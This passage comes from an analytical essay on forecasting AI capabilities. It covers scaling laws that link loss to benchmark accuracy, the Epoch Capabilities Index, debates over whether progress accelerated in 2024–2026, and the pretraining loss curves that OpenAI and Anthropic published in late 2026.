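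A more serious problem for two-step prediction is that the link between loss and accuracy depends on the data. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two datasets, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better at a given loss on web text, but C4 looked better at a given loss on computer code. Lourie, Cho and colleagues therefore use loss as a stand-in for capability only when the training data stays the same. But developers keep changing their data, and Patel and Han found that better data had saved more compute than better training recipes. Much of recent progress has therefore come from changes under which the second step, predicting accuracy from loss, is not known to work.

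Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) skipped forecasting loss and fitted accuracy directly to compute, using 130 runs with up to 17 billion parameters (*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*). Their average relative error was about 2%, compared with more than 6% for two-step methods, even though the two-step curves often fitted the smaller models well. They suspect that the second curve, from loss to accuracy, magnifies errors in the loss forecast. However, they extrapolated by at most 6.7-fold, so their comparison doesn't show which method is better for a hundredfold extrapolation.

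*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the records of many open models to predict how accuracy will develop, instead of using a fixed formula. Its mean error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve.

### Why scores follow an S-curve

Krajewski and colleagues chose their formula because it fitted the data:

−log(accuracy) = a / C^α

An argument from Fogelson and colleagues, who build on a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, leads to the same form. Let L be the reducible loss. By the definition of loss, the chance of producing one right token is about e^(−L). Suppose an answer has T tokens, all of which must be right, and treat them as independent. Then:

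accuracy ≈ (e^(−L))^T = e^(−L × T)

L falls with compute C as C^(−α). With α = 0.154, L halves each time compute grows 90-fold. The table is for a ten-token answer, starting from a model with L × T = 2, and includes two smaller models for comparison.

| Compute relative to the starting model | L × T | Chance of one right token | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8,100 | 8 | 45% | 0.03% |
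| 1/90 | 4 | 67% | 2% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% | 14% |
| 90 | 1 | 90% | 37% |
| 8,100 | 0.5 | 95% | 61% |
| 729,000 | 0.25 | 98% | 78% |

The last column forms an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and the curve is steepest at a score of about 37%. The same 90-fold increase in compute adds 2 points near the bottom and 24 in the middle. A straight line fitted to the early scores will therefore predict too little progress, and one fitted to the middle scores will eventually predict too much.

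The tokens of a real answer are not independent, since one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Benchmark performance also need not improve at the same rate as predictions of average text. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested the Delphi models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Every model below 10²² FLOP, including one at 10²¹, scored 2% or less, while the model at 10²³ scored 25.9%. With α = 0.154, a hundredfold increase in compute would raise a score of 2% to only about 15%. The general shape of the curve is more trustworthy than any particular exponent, and Krajewski and colleagues fit a separate exponent for each benchmark.

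### Sudden jumps in ability

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to "emergent abilities", where models perform at about chance level on a task until they reach a certain scale and then improve sharply. This worried forecasters and safety teams, because if a dangerous ability can appear without warning, testing smaller models offers little protection.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the metric. In the table above, the chance of a correct token rises steadily from 45% to 98%. But a metric that counts only completely correct answers stays near zero for much of that range and then rises sharply. Small tests make the jump look sharper. On a 200-question test, the model in the top row would almost certainly score zero, and the next one would get about four questions right.

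Their argument explains why an ability can seem to appear suddenly, but the change can still matter. Someone who needs a working program gains little from a model that gets most of the tokens right. Lourie, Hu and Cho also cite later work in which some jumps remained after the metric was changed. Other research suggests that certain abilities appear only once pretraining loss falls below a threshold.

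### Why multiple-choice scores stay hard to predict

Multiple-choice tests don't require long answers, so the argument about many tokens can't explain why their scores are erratic. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found another cause in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* by following the calculation of a score step by step, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

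A language model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, and the probability it gives to the correct choice rises quite regularly with compute. To score a multiple-choice question, however, researchers compare only the listed choices and take the one with the highest probability as the model's answer. If the correct choice out of four has a probability of 0.4, the model gets the question right when the other three have 0.2 each, but wrong when one of them has 0.6. The score therefore also depends on how the probability of each wrong choice changes with compute, which a scaling law for loss does not predict.

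Schaeffer and colleagues found that on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, compute correlated strongly (above 0.75) with the log-probability of the correct choice for about 90% of questions. When they rescaled the probabilities to the listed choices, that share fell to about 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, a smoother metric that gives partial credit for probability, didn't help because it also depends on the wrong choices. Predicting these scores properly would require a scaling law for the wrong choices as well. The probabilities of right and wrong choices tend to rise together, but for a given probability of the right choice, the probability on wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

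### Forecasting from scores near zero

Another problem is that small models score close to zero on hard benchmarks, so there is no trend to extend. Van Adrichem and colleagues get around this by giving the models hints. One method shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and another shows it the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. They then fit accuracy as a function of compute and the amount of help, and use the fit to predict how a large model would score with no help.

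With half the words of the solution hidden, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upward scored above 7% on GSM8K, which was enough to reveal a trend. Van Adrichem and colleagues used the stronger model for hints and fitted their curve to models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP. It predicted the 10²³ FLOP model's score to within 3 points. An ordinary scaling law's prediction was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low even when they included models of up to 10²² FLOP. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

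The Delphi forecasts are impressive over a thousandfold gap, but they relied on several training runs for each model size. With only one run per size, the mean error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also needs a worked solution for every problem, which is difficult to provide for tasks that people can't yet do. Because the large Delphi model already existed, the forecasts were tested on known results, unlike Marin's forecast of that model's loss.

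### Using the curves for frontier models

Training the largest Delphi model took 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that California and New York use as a threshold for frontier models. Extending its curves to that threshold would mean extrapolating by a factor of 1,000, the same as in the hinted forecast from 10²⁰ to 10²³. Frontier models differ from these families in more than compute. Krajewski and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts designs or include the reinforcement learning stage, which Gadre and colleagues also left out.

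AI companies are in a better position because they can train small versions of their own next model. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, predicting its performance on a coding benchmark from runs with as little as a thousandth of the compute. The overall trend was smooth, but performance on individual problems didn't always improve with scale. Outsiders rarely have access to a set of models like this, so they mostly rely on regressions over models from many developers.

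For an outsider, controlled experiments are most useful for estimating what more compute would do if nothing else changed. Under the simple formula with α = 0.154, ten times the compute would raise a score from 2% to about 6%, from 37% to about 50%, or from 78% to about 84%. A forecaster can adjust the exponent if scores on a benchmark have risen faster in the past, and should trust an average over many benchmarks more than any single one. Next year's model will probably also have better data and more reinforcement learning, and these curves can't show how much either will add.

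## Statistical comparisons of many models: capability indices

Researchers can study released models instead of training their own, and hundreds of released models now have public benchmark scores. In an observational study, researchers collect these scores, estimate each model's training compute where they can, and look for a pattern across developers. This is far cheaper than training models specially, and it can include frontier models. But it doesn't hold other factors constant, and models with more compute also tend to be newer, with better data and methods.

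A raw comparison of two models can wrongly suggest that cutting training compute by 90% makes a model slightly better. By the 6 × P × D rule, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, while DeepSeek-V3, released five months later by a Chinese developer, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In the index scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, Llama 3.1-405B has 129 and DeepSeek-V3 has 133.

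### Early forecasts from compute

David Owen of Epoch AI tested the most direct approach, predicting benchmark scores from training compute, in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). Owen fitted data from eleven model architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute, and checked how well the fit extrapolated over a tenfold increase. Forecasts of average performance on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, were off by 6 percentage points on average. Forecasts for individual tasks in the larger BIG-Bench collection were off by 18 points, which is better than chance but too imprecise for most decisions that depend on one ability.

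In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto looked for a few shared factors behind the scores of about 100 public models. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models, then the next best, and so on. The first combination accounted for about 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together for about 97%.

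Within a model family, the first factor rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. Families differed mainly in how much ability they got from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues could therefore combine many families in one analysis and use weaker models to forecast performance on harder tasks. For example, they found that scores on simple benchmarks predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent well. But forecasters still have to guess how efficiently a future family will turn compute into ability.

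### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

If one factor explains most of the variation, a single number per model is a reasonable summary. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates that number from benchmark scores alone. The fit doesn't use compute or release dates, so if the index rises with compute, that relationship was not built in by assumption.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the original version, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. That is less than a fifth of the scores there would be if every model had taken every test. To compare models that have few tests in common, the method gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, related by a logistic curve:

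expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The same formula can be turned around to get ability from a score:

ability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

Suppose benchmark 1 has a difficulty of 130, benchmark 2 is harder, and both have a slope of 0.1. Model A has scores on both benchmarks, but model B has a score only on benchmark 2.

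- Model A scores 73% on benchmark 1. Since ln(0.73 / 0.27) is about 1, its ability is 130 + 1/0.1 = 140.
- Model A scores 27% on benchmark 2, which puts that benchmark's difficulty 10 points above the model, at 150.
- Model B scores 73% on benchmark 2, so its ability is 160.

Model B was not tested on benchmark 1, but the formula predicts that it would score about 95%. Model A links the two benchmarks, and a long enough chain of such links can connect GPT-5 to models that would score zero on every benchmark still in use.

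In practice, the difficulties and slopes are unknown too, so a computer adjusts them and the abilities together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty would not change the predicted scores, nor would doubling them all and halving the slopes, so the scale is a matter of convention. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

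The slope measures how quickly scores on a benchmark change as models improve. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so the same improvement would look much larger to someone who followed only ARC-AGI than to someone who followed only WeirdML.

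Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version, which estimates a range of plausible values for each number. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that one reason for the change was to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At the recent pace of the frontier, that interval covers five to six months of progress, so the index often can't show which of two models released a few months apart is better.

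### What one number leaves out

The original index predicted scores fairly well on benchmarks with more than 40 results, explaining 81% of the variation on average. Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and to fall short on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes this as weak evidence that the companies optimize for different things. It also cites an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found a second factor in much the same data. He named it "Claudiness", meaning strength at coding combined with weakness at vision and mathematics.

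The choice of benchmarks therefore affects the ranking. If Epoch AI added several coding tests, the general score would shift towards coding, and Claude models would rise even though the models themselves had not changed. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, because the index counts each benchmark's average score as a single result, however many questions the benchmark contains.

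METR has its own index, the METR Capability Index, which Kinniment and colleagues use to describe how well public models perform on abilities relevant to AI research. It is narrower than the ECI, which mixes mathematics, coding, general knowledge and vision. A narrow index is in principle better for estimating how soon AI could automate AI research, because a model can gain points on a general index by getting better at recognizing places in photographs without getting any closer to being able to run an experiment.

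### The index and training compute

Plotted against the logarithm of training compute, index scores rise roughly in a straight line. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looks within families of models that share a training recipe, using this formula:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the effect of compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. Three families of Meta's Llama models had enough data to estimate k, which averaged 0.168 on the index's original scale. On that scale, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Ten times the compute therefore raised the score by 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, and better methods would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year without extra compute. The plausible range for that estimate is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5.

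Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which was 0.18 for the first Llama family, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 value implies that more of the progress came from methods, so it gives an estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency of 20-fold a year, compared with 4-fold or 5-fold for the other values. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* doubts the Llama 3.1 figure but finds no good reason to exclude it.

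The same discrepancy appears in the current index scores. Meta trained the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the larger model took ten times the compute. They score 98 and 114. In the Llama 3.1 family, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters adds 10 points, while going from 70 billion to 405 billion, with nearly six times the compute, adds less than 4. The smaller second gain could reflect real diminishing returns, but I would not put much weight on it, because the 8-billion model's interval alone runs from 104 to 121.

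The data that would most improve the estimate of k are missing. Epoch AI explained in a comment on the index's launch post that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, and that developers of closed models focus much less on small models. The estimate therefore depends on open models from one company, none newer than July 2024. It also reflects pretraining compute in models that predate the boom in reinforcement learning. Applying it to a 2026 model means assuming that compute still raises the index at the same rate as it did for those older models.

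### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Because the index covers several years on one scale, researchers can check whether progress has changed pace. The first attempt fitted two straight lines to the frontier and estimated from the data when the slope changed. The best fit put the change in April 2024. The frontier rose 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 after, or 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI noted a similar but smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

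*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tested this detection method on simulated data. When the pace of progress doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none, a false alarm rate far too high for its results to be conclusive on their own. The April date is also slightly odd, since OpenAI's first reasoning models came out only in September. Progress may have jumped when they arrived. Two connected lines can't reproduce a jump, so they fit the data best when the steeper line starts before it.

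The test on withheld data that Epoch AI ran in April 2026 is more reliable. It compared eight curves, including a straight line, a line with a bend, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and several curves that keep getting steeper. Epoch AI judged them mainly by how well they predicted the next six months. The separate lines predicted best overall across the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Some of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so the test is good evidence of acceleration but doesn't establish its exact form.

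The fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML results, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The WeirdML data also included only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the analysis could have missed a real change. The three measures that did accelerate all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

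Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the reasoning frontier rose by 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. When the first reasoning models appeared in mid-September 2024, their trend line was already almost 5 points above the non-reasoning trend line. However, Epoch AI counts every new model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so there is no comparison group after that date, and anything else that changed, such as spending on inference or the quality of training data, gets counted as an effect of reasoning.

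The tests changed at about the same time as the models. Benchmark designers aim for problems that current models find hard but not impossible, and developers train their models to do well on the benchmarks that people watch. If new reasoning tests arrived together with models trained to reason, the index would have shifted towards what those models do well, and some of the acceleration would be an artifact. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of LessWrong posts, raises the opposite possibility, that this mutual adjustment tends to produce straight lines whatever the underlying progress. Agreement between the ECI and the mathematics index doesn't rule out either effect, because the two share some benchmarks.

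Extending the September line gives a score of about 168.6 for late November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 165 to 175. The data site Globaia lists Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, at 174, near the top of the interval. The comparison is approximate because the two sources give GPT-4 different scores, 122 on Globaia and 126 in Epoch AI's September data.

### Acceleration at individual companies

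A frontier trend takes the best model from any company, so it can hide progress at individual companies. METR studied Anthropic separately in October 2026, with access to internal data. The main evidence it could publish was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI uses the same statistical method with both internal and external benchmarks, so its scores can't be compared directly with public ones.

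METR concluded that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled since October 2025. It attributes most of this to AI's help with research, largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Cotra describes the comparison period as the previous twelve months, while *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives it as March 2024 to October 2025 and reports an uncertainty range of 1.3-fold to 3-fold. Including unreleased internal models makes it hard to maintain that progress jumped once, with the arrival of the larger Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz notes that one could argue this from public models alone.

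dprkay redrew METR's graph with different selections of models and found a middle position that also fits well: a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope about 1.6 times the earlier one. On this view, progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. dprkay also points out that the error bars are very large.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered a different interpretation, that each company had a single speed-up of roughly twofold, at a different date. Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check for OpenAI and Anthropic:

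| Company | From | To | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 5.8 |
| OpenAI | o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 14.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 12.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 23.2 |

These figures are consistent with nostalgebraist's account. OpenAI's rate of improvement rose about 2.4-fold when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's rose about 1.8-fold a year later. But each rate is based on only two models, which were chosen with the dates of the supposed breaks in mind. The Anthropic result is especially sensitive to this choice. If the later period ends with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, to stay within the same line of models, the later rate falls to 17.5 points a year and the speed-up to 1.4-fold.

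METR and nostalgebraist could both be right about the size of Anthropic's speed-up and still disagree about whether progress will keep accelerating. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the gains should compound, and Anthropic's line should keep getting steeper. If each company gets one lasting boost from a new way of working or training, the line should stay straight at its new slope. A year of data at the new pace is too little to distinguish these possibilities, because the uncertainty in a single model's score equals months of progress.

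## The pretraining loss records published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Index scores measure finished models, so they can't separate better pretraining from improvements made afterwards. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a record of pretraining loss, which reflects pretraining alone. Both records plot loss against time but omit each model's training compute, which is needed to test the relationship between compute and loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's chart but wished it had training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

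### The two releases

OpenAI published first, on November 22. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which have been pretrained but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques harness the intelligence produced by one simple process, training a compressor on a very large amount of data.

Compression and prediction are equivalent because a program that predicts a text well needs to store only what it failed to predict. At a loss of 0.90 per token, storing the text takes 0.90 / ln(2), or about 1.30 bits per token. At a loss of 0.76, it takes about 1.10 bits.

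OpenAI has tracked this score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Losses then stayed nearly flat. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 although it came out almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, at 0.876. Losses began to fall again with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 0.732.

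Pachocki says that a model at a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The general trend is almost the only evidence for that expectation. Mowshowitz quotes a reaction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

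Anthropic replied on December 4 with its own curve, in the article by Kaplan, its chief science officer. 机器之心 reports the values. The loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, reached 0.237. The strongest model that Anthropic uses internally had the lowest loss, 0.225, in November.

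### Why only the shapes compare

Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but the two can't be compared directly because each company tests on its own private code, and one codebase may be easier to predict than the other.

The units differ too, because each company has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one model's tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's cuts it into 800, their losses per token are 0.90 and about 1.13.

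Kaplan therefore compares only the shapes of the curves (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). OpenAI's loss fell by 19% from GPT-4o to its November model, and Anthropic's also fell by 19% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its own November model. Even this match means very little, because training can reduce only the part of the loss above the irreducible minimum, and nobody outside the companies knows how large that part is on either codebase.

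A fair comparison of models' losses is technically possible. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models on the same texts, written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences between their tokenizers. For closed models, the companies would have to run such a test or let an outsider do it.

### The bend in OpenAI's curve

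Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses over time, leaving out the unreleased November model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

With other ways of fitting the trend, METR gets a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The estimate varies so much partly because the early slope is close to zero. If the early slope were 0.035 a year, the speed-up would be 4.5-fold with the same progress in 2026. The later slope is based on models from less than a year.

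A bend in this direction is surprising. In scaling laws from controlled experiments, each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so each drop is smaller than the last. If effective compute had grown at a steady rate, the curve should have flattened. Either effective compute grew much faster in 2026, or something changed that a simple scaling law doesn't cover.

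The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. The break coincides with a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then used computing capacity it had been unable to use before. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, enough time for a larger run of three or four months. gw doesn't insist that this explanation is true, but considers it the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

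If gw is right, the long-run average predicts future losses better than the slope since February. The loss fell by about 0.15 from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, or 0.04 a year. The two rates give different dates for Pachocki's next window. At the rate since February, 0.156 a year, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 by February 2027 and to 0.68 by March. At 0.04 a year, it would reach 0.70 in the second half of 2027 and 0.68 in early 2028.

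Anthropic's record somewhat supports the catch-up account. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of the difference to Anthropic's loss having kept falling before 2026. If a general change in AI research had caused the whole bend, the two curves would probably look more alike.

How much Anthropic sped up also depends on which models are counted. Its loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. It fell no faster, by about 0.017 a year, from Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5, which was released in September with a loss of 0.243. If the second period ends with the unreleased November model instead, the rate is 0.043 a year. This split is rough and may understate the speed-up in 2026, because it counts the drop to Mythos Preview itself in the earlier period.

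Another possible cause is that AI systems were speeding up the research. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of pretraining advances, like the recent one in mathematics, as soon as 2027. That would make the curve steeper still, whereas if the cause was catching up, progress should eventually return to a slower pace. OpenAI's November model doesn't show a slowdown yet, but it may belong to the same series of scale-ups.

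### Doubts about the measurement

Some of the bend could be a measurement effect caused by a change of tokenizer. OpenAI moved from cl100k to o200k between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary, so it tends to split a text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict.

If o200k needs 3% fewer tokens for OpenAI's test code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be 0.877 in the old units, a shift about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Without a correction for the new tokenizer, the losses would understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and make the flat stretch look flatter than it was. A tokenizer change wouldn't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI switched again.

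OpenAI also admits that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The small size is less of a problem here because every model is tested on the same code, so a passage that happens to be easy lowers all the losses together. The larger risk is that the code isn't typical of what people want models to understand.

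Ord raised the related objection that developers now train their models more heavily on code. A company that adds code to its training data will get a lower loss on a code test even if the model predicts other text no better. Ivanov tested whether the choice of text mattered by measuring loss on code, web text and a mixture of other sources. The three losses were strongly correlated, and the choice made little difference to how well loss predicted capability. This suggests that loss on code is generally a reasonable measure, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI's models in 2026 improved more on code than on other text.

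### Does loss track capability?

Kaplan compared the losses of both companies' models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows the figures reported by 机器之心. Losses can be compared only between models from the same company. Small differences in AECI between the companies also mean little, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

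| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
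| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 are another example of reinforcement learning raising scores substantially while barely changing the loss. The Sonnet models gained more than 10 points at the same loss. GPT-4.5 is the clearest counterexample to ranking models by loss, since its loss was lower than o3's but it scored 12 points less.

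Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A model with a low loss is probably capable, but one with a higher loss may be just as capable if its developer did more to improve it after pretraining.

Loss tracks the index better among the Claude models of 2026. In the last seven rows, the index rises as the loss falls, except that the August internal model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points less. Developers who train a series of models with broadly similar methods can therefore get useful forecasts from loss, and Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool for that purpose. But these rows are weak evidence for outsiders, because the loss and the later training were both improving over the same few months.

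Ivanov tried to separate the two statistically, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The regression predicts a model's public index score from its base model's loss and its release date:

index score = a − b × loss + c × date

The estimate of c, the yearly improvement at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The frontier of open-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so improvement at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast as overall progress. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

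The date in this regression stands for everything that improved over time apart from loss, including reinforcement learning, longer answers and closer attention to the benchmarks in the index. Closed models have sometimes gained much faster at a fixed loss. The Sonnet models improved by about 16 AECI points a year, and OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to o3 by about 24. Both examples come from the period when large-scale reinforcement learning was new, so they may show larger gains from it than is typical.

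### Why the index did not bend with the loss

If loss reflects even part of a model's ability, capability scores should have risen faster when loss began falling seven times as fast. According to METR, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor its own METR Capability Index shows a break in early 2026. Earlier, from September 2024, Epoch AI's frontier trend was already rising by 14 points a year even though OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat.

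Techkoll reports that on December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed as an explanation that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. One model might give up or repeat itself after a page of reasoning, while another with the same loss might use the next ten pages to find and fix its mistakes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so a model that uses them better can score higher at the same loss.

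OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 would then have come mainly from its models getting much better at using long answers, while the loss stayed flat. In 2026, the loss fell quickly, and pretraining would have contributed more of the gain. The index could rise steadily throughout only if gains from longer answers slowed at about the time that gains from pretraining sped up, which would be something of a coincidence. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a research note that had less review than its reports.

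Researchers could test the hypothesis by allowing every model only a very short answer. If it holds, scores should follow the loss more closely and bend upwards in early 2026. According to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's article, OpenAI found that as loss fell, its models could do more tasks without writing out a chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning before an answer), which weakly supports the hypothesis.

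A simpler possibility is that the indices did bend in 2026, but too slightly to stand out from the errors in individual scores.

### From loss back to effective compute

Forecasters would like to use the loss records to measure effective compute directly. In a scaling law, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−α), so a fall from one loss to another implies this increase in effective compute:

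increase = ((old loss − irreducible loss) / (new loss − irreducible loss))^(1/α)

The calculation needs the irreducible loss, which neither company has published. The value of 1.69 from the Chinchilla experiments won't work, because OpenAI's losses on its own code are already far below that. For illustration only, the table shows what a fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.80 would mean under different assumptions, with α = 0.154 as in the Chinchilla experiments.

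| Assumed irreducible loss | Reducible loss before and after | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 → 0.80 | 2.1-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.40 → 0.30 | 6.5-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 14-fold |
| 0.65 | 0.25 → 0.15 | 28-fold |
| 0.7 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 90-fold |

The same measured improvement could therefore represent less than a year of progress at recent rates, or several years. The range is even wider for larger drops in loss. The drop from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 implies that effective compute grew 17-fold if the irreducible loss is 0.5 and about 2,400-fold if it is 0.7.

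OpenAI's results narrow the range of possible irreducible losses only a little. Its November model reached 0.732, so the irreducible loss must be lower than that. If Pachocki is right that OpenAI will enter the window from 0.70 to 0.68, the irreducible loss must also be below 0.68, which rules out only the last row of the table.

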